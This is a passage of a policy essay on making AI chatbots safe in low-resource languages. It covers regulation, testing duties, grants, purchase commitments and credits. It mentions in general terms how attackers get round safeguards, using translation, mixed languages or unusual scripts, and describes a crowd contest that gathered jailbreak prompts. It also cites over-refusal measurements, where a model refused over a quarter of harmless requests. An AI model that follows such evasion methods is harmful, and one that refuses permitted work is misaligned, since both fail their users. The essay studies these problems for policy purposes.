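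A model trained on little Hausa text is probably weak in Hausa, so the summaries could help a regulator decide where to look. But they don't cover safety tests, and many developers have not published a summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that only one of the summaries the lab could find came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

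The Act sets further duties for the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's safety rules, requires tests that match the skills of likely attackers and the conditions in which people will use the model. It does not mention human languages. A regulator could argue that the testing requirement covers them, since an attacker can translate a request for free, but the chapter's examples of conditions of use are about software and tools.

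The chapter also covers only risks that have a significant impact on the EU market. Every company must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. The chapter would not cover a Hausa scam aimed at Nigerians.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, may eventually help ordinary people more. They require data that suits the place where a system will operate, a requirement that could reasonably cover the languages spoken there. But amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

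### American state laws

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that includes "the languages supported by the frontier model". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define "supported". The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no similar rule for languages. While the bill was before the legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

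Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The summaries don't have to report results by language, and most local fraud and incitement would fall below the threshold.

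New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. But New York is also creating an office that can adopt rules to implement the law, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. That office might be able to define "supported" without waiting for the legislature.

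Congress could override both laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to suspend state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress attached a language requirement to that power, a regulator would have some of the leverage the FDA has over a company waiting for approval.

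### What counts as a supported language

Anthropic could say that Claude supports ten languages, 15 or hundreds, depending on the definition of support. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists 11 options under "Supported Languages", two of them for Spanish. These are settings for menus and buttons, and the page adds that people can chat with Claude in any language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which is for software developers, gives exam scores in 15 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and states that Claude can read and write most of the world's languages that use standard Unicode characters.

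If a duty applies only to the languages a developer lists as supported, the developer can avoid it for other languages by not listing them, and still earn money from the people who use them.

A rule based on actual use would be harder to evade. A developer could run language-detection software on a sample of conversations and report only totals, to protect privacy. A language would count as supported once it had, for example, 50,000 monthly users. Detection software makes more mistakes in low-resource languages, so speakers should be able to ask the regulator to add a language the count missed.

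The duty would have to apply to each model separately. Claude Fable 5.2's exam score in Yoruba is 98.5 percent of its English score, but the figure for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 is 87.0 percent. These exams do not measure safety, but a developer could not assume that a safety result for one model holds for the other.

### Four possible designs

A government that wanted to go beyond current law could choose among four kinds of obligation, or combine them.

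| Design | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of tested languages | Developers of large models | Each release | Compare the published results with the test records |
| Duty to test advertised languages | Any developer that advertises a language | An advertisement or a list of supported languages | Have native speakers repeat some of the tests |
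| Safety floor | Developers with many users in a language | Offering a model to those users | Run a private test that native speakers grade |
| Procurement condition | Companies that sell to public bodies | A bid or contract | Test the product before paying in full |

### Disclosure of tested languages

Disclosure would be the easiest obligation to add, because California and New York could extend the reports they already require. The most likely failure is that a developer truthfully reports that it tested almost nothing, just as X could report that it had no Dutch moderators. A developer could also test its model on 20 machine-translated prompts and list the language as tested.

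Disclosure rules seem to make companies publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

A stricter requirement could prevent some of this. The regulator would choose the languages, so that a developer could not leave out those in which its model performs badly. For each language, the developer would report how many prompts it used, who wrote and graded them, and how often the model gave harmful answers, refused harmless requests or misunderstood the prompt. If the developer had not tested a language, its chatbot would have to tell people so when they wrote in that language, since few of them will read a system card.

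Random samples would help expose poor translations. Under the EU code, companies already give the regulator at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A similar rule could require five from each language. At the error rates that Ning and colleagues found in unrevised machine translations, a sample of five prompts would include at least one faulty translation about 89 percent of the time in Malay and almost always in Bengali. A native speaker could read the sample in minutes. To cover local harms, the rule should also require some prompts written by native speakers.

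California's law also requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, but doesn't specify the language. Facebook's users in Myanmar had to complain in English for years. A disclosure rule could require developers to list the languages in which they accept and investigate complaints, which would address a part of safety coverage that no test measures.

### A duty to test advertised languages

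It seems fair to require a company that advertises that its chatbot works in Swahili to test it in Swahili. The rule resembles ordinary consumer protection, and a small developer can limit its costs by advertising fewer languages. But any developer could avoid the duty by supporting a language without advertising it, unless the duty depended on actual use instead.

Developers would also ask for more time, sometimes with good reason, given the shortage of qualified testers that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The EU code excuses a company from hiring independent evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as one example of an adequate search. The same exception in a language rule would excuse companies from testing in the languages with the fewest experts.

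The EU code's short extensions are a better model than the long deferrals allowed for drug studies in children. Under the code, a company may submit its safety report up to 15 business days late, but only if it provides an interim report and the regulator believes it is acting in good faith. A language duty could allow one short extension on similar terms and require a warning to users in the meantime.

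Some developers may avoid new tests by describing a new model as a variant of an old one. The AI Accountability Lab has already encountered this problem with OpenAI's Luna and Sol, because OpenAI may not owe a separate training-data summary for Sol if Luna is its base model. A small change in training can alter safety in one language but not another, so a testing duty should cover every version a developer offers to the public.

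### A safety floor

The EU code contains something like a floor. Companies must set measurable limits for each major risk and may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must fix, restrict or withdraw it. But each company writes its own limits, and none has to set one for any particular language. A legal floor would instead set a number, such as harmful answers to no more than 5 percent of harmful requests in Hausa.

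Chance would decide whether some models near the limit pass. If the limit were 5 percent on a test of 500 prompts, a model that truly gives harmful answers 4 percent of the time would fail about one time in ten, and a model with a true rate of 6 percent would pass about one time in five. Disagreement among graders would add to the error. A regulator could reduce this problem by using larger tests and penalizing only models that clearly exceed the limit.

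Over-refusal is the most likely failure. After its first round of training, Neuwinger and colleagues' version of Olmo would have met a 5 percent limit while refusing more than a quarter of harmless requests. A floor therefore needs separate limits for refusals of harmless requests and for answers that don't address the request. With a combined score, a developer could offset poor results on one measure with good results on another.

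A developer could meet a limit set relative to English by making the English version less safe, although such a limit might seem fairer than a fixed one. Grok would have passed a test of this kind in Bengali because it gave unsafe answers even more often in English.

A separate floor for each language would also miss prompts that mix languages or use an unusual script. The Forum lists both as ways to get around safeguards, and people in many places routinely mix languages in conversation. The regulator's test would need to include some such prompts.

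### Conditions in public contracts

A health ministry that buys a chatbot for its clinics can require safety coverage in Hausa without a new law. It can have native speakers, including nurses, test the product and hold back part of the payment until the company fixes the problems they find. The condition binds only companies that want the contract, so it gives no company a reason to stop offering a language to the public.

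The supplier may improve only the ministry's version, for example by adding a Hausa filter that the public chatbot lacks. The contract could require the same safeguards in both versions. A small or poor country may also receive no acceptable bids and drop the condition. Governments that share a language, as Nigeria and Niger share Hausa, could agree on one test, so that a company could do the work once and qualify in both countries.

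Procurement works only if the government wants to protect the people concerned. Myanmar's government would hardly have insisted on better protection for the Rohingya. Minorities in a similar position would have to rely on rules made outside their country.

### The invented example under different rules

In the example from the first section, languages A, B and C have 80 million, 8 million and 0.8 million speakers, and coverage costs $1 million a year in each. Suppose that testing a model and publishing the results, without fixing anything, costs $50,000 a year per language. The table shows the developer's yearly profit.

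| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obligation | Covered, $11 million | Not covered, $0.8 million | Not covered, $0.08 million |
| Coverage in every advertised language | Covered, $11 million | Unlisted and not covered, up to $0.8 million | Unlisted and not covered, up to $0.08 million |
| Coverage in every language served | Covered, $11 million | Covered, $0.2 million | Dropped, $0 |
| Testing and publication in every language served | Covered, $11 million | Tested, $0.75 million | Tested, $0.03 million |

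If coverage is a condition of serving a language, B brings in $1.2 million and costs $1 million, so the developer covers it and keeps a profit of $0.2 million. C would bring in only $0.12 million, for a loss of $0.88 million, so the developer drops it. In general, a developer that earns b per speaker without coverage and a more with it covers a language of N speakers voluntarily when

aN ≥ c

where c is the cost of coverage. Under the condition, it does so when

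(a + b)N ≥ c

because it would otherwise lose all its revenue from the language. With the example's figures, the smallest language worth covering falls from 20 million speakers to about 6.7 million. The rule brings coverage to B's 8 million speakers and takes the chatbot away from C's 0.8 million.

A duty limited to advertised languages achieves nothing here. The developer earns $0.2 million from language B if it advertises and covers it, and up to $0.8 million if it doesn't advertise it. It would keep advertising B only if stopping cost more than $0.6 million in lost sales.

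Requiring developers only to test and publish the results keeps all three languages available, because C still makes a small profit. This doesn't directly make B or C safer, but speakers, journalists and possible funders would know how bad the problem is. A government could combine the two rules by requiring tests in every language and full coverage only above a certain number of users.

A stronger version would make coverage in all three languages a condition of selling in A, just as an American drug company must study children to sell a new drug to adults. The developer would make $10.32 million instead of $11.88 million, so it would stay in business and pay for C out of its profits from A. This works only if the rule prevents the developer from dropping C and the government making the rule controls a market as valuable as A.

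### Whether losing a language is worse than unsafe service

Losing the chatbot would probably harm most speakers of C more than using an untested one. Most requests are harmless, and people use chatbots for translation, schoolwork and letters to officials. Those who also speak a more widely spoken language can switch to it, as Wu speakers can write in Mandarin. Those who speak only C would lose the most, and they probably have the fewest other sources of help.

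Suppose 80,000 speakers of C use the chatbot and each gets help worth $20 a year, or $1.6 million in total. Dropping the language is better only if it prevents more than $1.6 million of harm a year. If half of the people making harmful requests would move to another model, the chatbot would have to be causing more than $3.2 million of harm a year to justify dropping the language.

This comparison gives a dollar of convenience the same weight as a dollar of injury, and the harm may fall on people who never use the chatbot. If a false rumor leads to an attack on a village, the villagers are not compensated by the letters the chatbot translates for others. Where mass violence is a real possibility, as in Myanmar before 2017, withdrawal could be justified even if it left most users worse off.

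The EU code allows a company to restrict how people use a model instead of removing it from the market. A developer could block mass-produced political posts in a language for some months while still offering translation and homework help. But it would need to recognize such posts in that language, which is difficult without some of the safety coverage it lacks.

### Whether a developer can withdraw a language

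Withdrawing Oromo from a model is harder than withdrawing a drug from sale, because the model's knowledge of Oromo is mixed in with everything else it has learned. Removing Oromo from a language menu leaves that knowledge in place. The developer could leave Oromo text out of the next model's training data, but it would have to find all of it first, and the current model would be unchanged.

The most practical method is a filter that detects Oromo and blocks the conversation. It would have to check answers as well as requests, because anyone can write in English and ask for a reply in Oromo. That would also stop an English-speaking doctor from translating instructions for a patient. A filter might confuse Zulu with the closely related Xhosa and block both. Attackers could try to evade the filter with the mixed languages and unusual scripts that the Forum describes, or write the text in English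 and translate it elsewhere.

Withdrawing support for a language would mostly affect ordinary users and stop few determined attackers. This makes withdrawal a poor remedy for the danger, but it also weakens a developer's threat to leave. A regulator could treat a language as withdrawn only if the developer blocks it. The developer would then have to turn away paying users to escape the duty, rather than just edit the list of supported languages on its website.

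A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, after releasing it. Even if the developer stops offering the files, people who have already downloaded them can keep using the model.

### Small and open-weight developers

Thresholds based on computing power exempt most small developers, but also many models that matter in poor countries. Small models are cheap to run, and some are much less safe outside English. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored badly in the African languages that Azime and colleagues tested, is far below California's threshold. The EU counts a model as general-purpose if its training took at least about 10^23 operations, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but exempts free and open-source models from most documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

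Compute thresholds also become outdated. The EU code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. The number of people who use a model in a given language would be a better basis for a duty to make it safe in that language, since it is closer to the number of people at risk.

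Applying the same duty to everyone would hurt the developers most committed to neglected languages. By the earlier estimate, grading one existing test costs roughly $1,800 per language for each version of a model, or $90,000 for 50 languages. Google could easily pay this for every release, but a university group could not. A local company that served only language C would have to close if the law required full coverage.

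The EU code lets small companies submit less detailed reports and ask the regulator for help. A language rule could go further and have the regulator supply the test and pay the graders. The regulator could also download open-weight models and run the test on them without the developer's cooperation.

However, testing an open model's original files is not enough, because anyone can retrain a copy and remove its safeguards. For widely used products built on open models, the duty should fall on the company that offers the product to the public. That company knows which languages its customers use and can add a filter or fix a fault, while the original developer may not know the product exists.

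## Paying for safety through grants, purchase commitments and tradable credits

If a duty to provide safety coverage would put a small developer out of business or lead a large one to drop a language, a government or charity could pay for the coverage instead. Donors already spend millions of dollars on AI in low-resource languages, but most of the money seems to go to speech recordings, text collections and apps.

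### What language grants pay for now

In February 2025, the Gates Foundation and other donors pledged $10 million to make AI models work in more African languages. The foundation's Zameer Brey estimated that about 40 languages would need $50 million over four years (Cheney, 2025, *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*). That comes to $1.25 million per language, or a little over $300,000 a year.

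The Masakhane Research Foundation, part of the network of African language researchers of the same name, has received two large grants. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records almost $5 million over 40 months for language models and tools, and allAfrica's *Google Announces $37m Funding in Africa* reports another $3 million from Google. The research foundation runs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which aims to give one billion Africans useful AI tools by 2029. The Hub plans ethical rules for collecting data, but the safety of the finished models is not among its three priorities, which are data, research and innovation.

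The Hub also leads a grant program called LINGUA Africa, together with Microsoft, Google's charity and the Gates Foundation. The program is worth over $1 million, according to *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026). ICTworks reports that a project could receive up to $50,000 in cash for a data set, $100,000 for a model or tool, and $250,000 for a service tested with real users, plus computing credits. The program selected 26 of more than 800 applications, according to Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants*.

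Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the winning projects, which will cover more than 50 languages and include a legal model in Somali, a telemedicine app in Krio and an archive of Tanzanian Sign Language. Test sets were eligible for funding, but no project title mentions safety, though some projects may still include safety checks. Microsoft's *LINGUA* lists 11 winners of a similar European program, two of which clearly deal with safety. The University of Iceland is writing safety tests in Icelandic, and the University of Naples aims to protect speakers of Italian dialects from AI-written health misinformation.

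Current AI, a nonprofit that launched in 2025 with €100 million from the French government, has far more money but has granted little of it. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reports total commitments of over $400 million and first grants of $3.2 million, which went to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants will pay for tools for auditing AI systems, which are the only funded work close to safety coverage, as well as data sets in more than 50 African languages and offline tools that keep Indigenous data in the Amazon.

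Some of this general language work has to come before safety work. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Safer AI for All Languages* that testers cannot probe a model's safeguards in a language it barely understands. They suggest moving in stages, from recognizing the script to following instructions and eventually to full safety training and monitoring. But a model in the middle stages can already write a scam, so donors should not leave safety until the end.

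Starting earlier would not take much money. If donors reserved 5 percent of Brey's $50 million for safety, each of the 40 languages would get $62,500. That would pay for about 34 rounds of grading by native speakers, using the earlier estimate of $1,800 to grade one version of a model.

Donors also risk paying for work that companies will soon do themselves. Chenai Chair, who directs the Hub, recalls in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact Linguistic Diversity* (2026) that people used to laugh at proposals for AI in African languages. Chair thinks investors have arrived because the market is opening up. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in CEPA's *AI Has a Language Problem* that the market is unlikely to close the gap, and that governments need criteria for choosing languages because they cannot invest in thousands at once. Both could be right about different languages.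 Swahili appears in five of the 26 LINGUA Africa projects and has a growing market, while Tjwao, which appears in one, is much less likely to attract a company.

### A market in local language data

The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* proposes replacing scattered projects with a market. A central fund would reward people for contributing data, and every developer could use that data. Sharing is efficient because one company can train on a recording without leaving less of it for others.

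The proposed market has four components:

- **Validation.** Members of local communities would review each other's contributions, since a distant office cannot judge whether a sentence makes sense to farmers in rural Congo.
- **Payment.** Contributors would earn more for data that allows more people to use a service, such as medical or farming advice.
- **Privacy.** The market would need people's consent and ways to remove sensitive details from text and disguise voices.
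- **Feedback.** Companies that use the data would share information about users' requests, which would help to improve the next version.

The Center's researchers say their design is incomplete. Payment is the hardest part because nobody can reliably trace how one person's recordings affect a model trained on billions of other items. Reviewers could also agree to approve each other's bad data. To prevent this, the researchers propose using several reviewers from distant places that share a culture, which could work for Swahili but is unlikely to work for a language spoken in a single district. They also leave open how companies could share users' requests without exposing the users.

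This market would suit safety data poorly because it pays contributors when their data increases use. A recording that helps a chatbot understand Hausa farmers would earn its contributor money, but a list of slurs that trains the chatbot to refuse certain requests may slightly reduce use and would earn its contributor nothing. Open licenses are also a problem, because test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. A safety fund would have to pay for something other than use and keep some of its data private.

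The feedback component is more promising. If companies had to send users' complaints as well as their requests back to local organizations, those organizations could spot new scams or slurs that no test set contains. This would support incident handling, which current language grants barely address.

### A purchase commitment for verified coverage

Grants pay for materials that a developer may never use, whereas a purchase commitment would pay for a safer chatbot, whatever materials went into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists advance market commitments, tax credits and public procurement among the ways to encourage private work on society's resilience to AI. But detailed designs are scarce. The essay *Pulling on AI safety with money*, which argues for more pull funding (payment for results), says its author had seen "practically nothing about this topic".

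A funder could announce a language, a test and a yearly sum in advance, and pay each developer according to the rule

payment = R × s

Here R is the yearly sum and s is the share of the year's conversations in that language held on model versions that had passed the test. If use was steady and a developer replaced a tested model with an untested one after nine months, s would be 0.75 and a $1 million commitment would pay $750,000. The developer therefore earns less if it lets coverage lapse, which a single payment can't ensure once it has been made. Because s is a share, the developer also can't earn more by signing up users for an unsafe product, as it could if it were paid per user.

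A developer could still raise s to 100 percent by offering the tested version to a few people and blocking everyone else, so the contract would have to require that ordinary users in the language get access on the same terms as users in English.

The funder should hire native speakers as testers, give them private questions, and apply the same separate limits as a safety floor. To calculate s, it would also need to know how many conversations each version handled. Developers could probably supply this, since the Center for Global Development notes that several laboratories already publish detailed statistics on how people use their products. But those statistics focus on employment and contain little information about the poorest users.

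The most likely failure is paying for safety that already exists. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost as well in ten African languages as in English without such a payment. A funder should test the models on the market before it announces the commitment, and exclude languages in which they already pass. If the funder tests the original version of a released model, the developer cannot make it look worse to qualify.

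Even so, the next model might have passed without the commitment. To find out, the funder could list 20 eligible languages, pick ten by lottery for the first commitment and compare the two groups a year or two later. The evaluators of the pneumococcal vaccine commitment had no such comparison. Some of the safety training in the ten chosen languages would carry over to the others, so the difference between the groups would understate what the money achieved, but even a rough estimate would be better than a guess.

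The scheme costs more when developers compete for the same speakers. In the invented example, one developer loses $0.96 million a year by covering language C. If two developers each had half of C's speakers, each would gain $0.02 million from coverage but lose $0.98 million overall, so the funder would need $1.96 million to protect the same people. A funder could save money by paying only the developer with the most users, but the other developers' models would remain unsafe, and attackers would use them.

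The total could still be small compared with other purchase commitments. A program director at the Center for Global Development says few such commitments have followed the vaccine pilot because they are expensive and slow to design, and few institutions can run them. The director's group has designed schemes costing from $12 million, for sensors that check drinking water, to several billion dollars. At the example's figures, $12 million would pay one developer to cover 12 languages like language C for a year. The shortage of institutions is the more serious obstacle, because the funder would have to find and supervise graders in all 12 languages.

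One candidate is a public-private partnership modeled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, which Uyi Stewart of the nonprofit Data.org has called for. Another is the coalition behind the Gates Foundation's language pledge. Several of its members are developers that would receive the money, so it would need a separate body to choose the tests and grade the answers.

Payment after testing also suits large companies better than small ones. A local developer may not be able to pay annotators for a year before it earns anything. The funder could advance part of the sum as a grant and subtract it from the later payment, though it would lose some advances.

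### A shared test fund and prizes

Developers can share much of the cost of testing, because the same questions and graders can serve all of them. A government could charge every large developer a small levy and put the money into a common fund to pay for writing the tests, hiring native speakers to grade the answers and awarding prizes for finding new failures. The levy should depend on a developer's total revenue. If it depended on the number of languages or on revenue in each one, a developer could pay less by serving fewer people in neglected languages.

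With a levy of 0.01 percent of revenue, a developer that takes in $20 billion a year would pay $2 million. By the earlier estimate, grading one version in 50 languages costs about $90,000, so the levy would cover 22 versions, not counting the cost of writing and replacing the questions. The smaller developer in the invented example has yearly revenue of $12.88 million from all three languages. A 1 percent levy would raise $128,800, which is enough to test its model in B and C at $50,000 each but far too little to fix it.

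Companies and charities have already tried pooling money voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has paid for two rounds of research grants, and its aims include outside evaluation. The Forum now manages the fund directly and plans to spend what is left on narrow projects. A levy would provide steadier income. It would also prevent free-riding, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies as a reason for too little safety research. That paper argues that compulsory insurance through a jointly owned insurer would in effect make AI companies share the cost of such research, but it still considers public grants essential.

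The GSMA and Zindi contest for African languages used prizes to collect attacks, or prompts meant to make a model misbehave. According to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), 320 people submitted 42,329 attacks for a share of $5,000. The organizers removed invalid entries and thousands of near-copies, had AI judges grade the rest, and kept only attacks that worked repeatedly. This left 4,216 attacks, about one in ten, at a cost of $1.19 each in prize money.

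The price understates the work involved, because most participants earned nothing and the organizers had to sort through ten entries for each one they kept. The final set also depends on AI judges, which TukaBench found unreliable in some of the same languages. Because the set contains only successful attacks, it can't measure over-refusal, and a model's failure rate on it would not show how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

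Participants mostly chose the languages with the most speakers and data. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 78 percent of the attacks are in Swahili (33.4 percent), Hausa (21.6), Yoruba (14.1) or Igbo (9.3). Amharic has far more speakers than Igbo but only 3.3 percent of the attacks, or about 140. The set covers 18 African languages, and ten of them, together with prompts that mix languages, make up the last 5 percent. The organizers had tried to prevent this by basing 20 percent of each score on diversity, including variety of languages, but the incentive was evidently too weak.

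A levy-funded prize could instead have a separate budget for each language and raise the payment for each valid attack until enough are submitted. Oromo speakers would then compete only with each other, not with the much larger number of people writing in Swahili. The fund's administrators would need to know how many good tests each language already has and pay native speakers to check a sample of the winning entries, but they would not need any information about developers' costs.

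A larger problem is that developers can ignore the results. Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that the organizers published no scores for any model, so the tests' value depends on companies choosing to run them. A fund with legal backing could run the tests itself and publish the scores. Because developers would be paying for tests that might embarrass them, they should have no vote on the questions or the choice of graders.

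### A tradable credit

Like the priority review voucher, a tradable credit appeals to governments because it needs no budget. One version would require each large developer to hold a set number of credits every year. A developer would earn a credit by covering a neglected language for a year, and could sell spare credits to a developer that had too few. The closest existing proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), would use a market to make AI models more efficient, not safer. It cites the success of tradable permits in reducing air pollution cheaply.

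Pollution permits work because it makes little difference which of two neighboring factories cuts its emissions. Safety coverage, however, protects only the users of the product that has it. Suppose 80,000 speakers of language C use a large company's chatbot and 800 use a local one. If the local company covers C and sells the credit to the large company, the large company meets its obligation, but its 80,000 users are no safer.

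The regulator could fix this by weighting each credit by the number of users it protects, which would require usage figures for every product and language. Alternatively, developers could trade only things that others can reuse, such as test questions, training data and filters. Each developer would still have to pass the test with its own chatbot. The second option is simpler, and it would help a local company earn money from its knowledge of the language.

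The other version works more like the drug voucher. A developer that covered a neglected language would earn a credit that exempted it from some other regulation or sped up an official decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced regulatory hurdles, along with purchase commitments, as a possible incentive. Since there are few approval queues to shorten, the obvious reward is lighter oversight, such as a later audit or a smaller fine.

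This design is the most dangerous. A company might cover a small language such as Igala and use the credit to delay an audit of whether its main model helps with cyberattacks. If companies could sell the credits, the highest bidder would probably be the one with the most to fear from an audit. The regulator would have to weigh the danger each exemption creates against the danger the language coverage prevents. It could limit the credit to harmless favors, such as a discount on fees or an earlier meeting with officials, but few developers would spend $1 million a year to earn those.

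Verification is also harder when credits are traded. Both the seller and the buyer gain if a model passes a weak test, so neither has reason to report it. The regulator would have to run the tests itself, keep a public register and cancel credits when a developer replaced the tested model. Buyers would then risk losing credits because another developer replaced its model, which would lower the price of credits and the reward for earning them.

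Credits counted by language, or flat payments for each language, would tempt developers to split one language into several, as orphan drug companies split diseases. Suppose language B has four dialects, the same $1 million of work covers them all, and a funder pays $0.7 million per language. By counting each dialect as a language, the developer would collect $2.8 million instead of $0.7 million without protecting anyone else.

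A rule against funding any dialects would be too strict. One LINGUA Africa project is adapting speech technology to the Hausa of Kano, Sokoto, Zaria and Katsina, and the Center for Global Development notes that inland Swahili in Congo differs from coastal Swahili in Kenya. A safer rule would fix the list of languages in advance and add a dialect only if its speakers show that a model passing in the main language fails in the dialect. The funder would pay only for the extra work by native speakers, not for another full program of training and testing.

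### Payments alone and payments combined with a duty

The invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Without payments, the developer covers A but would lose $0.6 million a year by covering B and $0.96 million by covering C. The table assumes the developer accepts any payment that at least covers its loss.

| Rule | A | B | C | Yearly public cost | What the payer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
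| $0.7 million for any covered language | Paid, already covered | Paid, newly covered | Not covered | $1.4 million | Which languages pass the test |
| $0.96 million for any covered language | Paid, already covered | Paid, newly covered | Paid, newly covered | $2.88 million | The above, and the loss in the least profitable language |
| Exact payments to B and C | Unpaid, already covered | Paid $0.6 million | Paid $0.96 million | $1.56 million | The cost of coverage and the revenue it adds, for each language |
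| Duty to cover every language served, with a payment for C | Unpaid, already covered | Unpaid, covered because of the duty | Paid $0.88 million | $0.88 million | Which languages people use, which the developer would drop, and C's costs and total revenue |

A flat reward of $0.7 million wastes half its budget on A and still leaves out C. Raising the reward enough to include C doubles the total and pays B $0.36 million more than necessary. Paying exactly what each case requires avoids both problems, but the developer knows its costs and revenue much better than the funder does and earns more by exaggerating its losses.

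Under the duty, the developer would cover language B without payment, because it would still make a small profit there. It would withdraw from language C, where coverage costs $0.88 million more than total revenue, unless someone paid the difference.

The combination is cheaper for the public mainly because the developer bears more of the cost. The developer pays $0.6 million for B and gives up its $0.08 million profit in C, which together make up the full $0.68 million difference from exact payments. Whether that is fair depends on whether people see safety coverage as an extra service or as part of selling a chatbot responsibly. The second view seems more reasonable for a company that makes over $11 million a year than for a local firm that serves only C.

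The developer could also bluff. If it persuaded the funder that B would bring in only $0.8 million with coverage, instead of $1.2 million, it could collect $0.2 million for work it would have done anyway. Audited revenue by language would expose the bluff. Refusing to pay would also expose it, as long as withdrawal means actually blocking B's users, because the developer would lose money by carrying out its threat to withdraw.

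But the funder might refuse to pay because it wrongly believes the developer is bluffing. If coverage in B did cost $1.3 million, the developer would lose $0.1 million a year under the duty and stop serving 8 million people. The same mistake does less damage under payments alone, because a developer that finds the offer too low continues its service without coverage. A government that combines a duty with payments should therefore keep some money in reserve and require enough notice of withdrawal to check the developer's figures and make an offer.

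The payment for C should also fall as the technology improves. If most safety training carried over from other languages and coverage cost $0.37 million, as in the earlier calculation, the payment would need to be only $0.25 million a year. A five-year contract at $0.88 million would then overpay by $0.63 million a year. Resetting the payment annually would prevent this, but the developer would have little reason to look for savings if each one reduced its next payment. Letting it keep part of the savings for a year or two would cost the funder more at first but probably less later.
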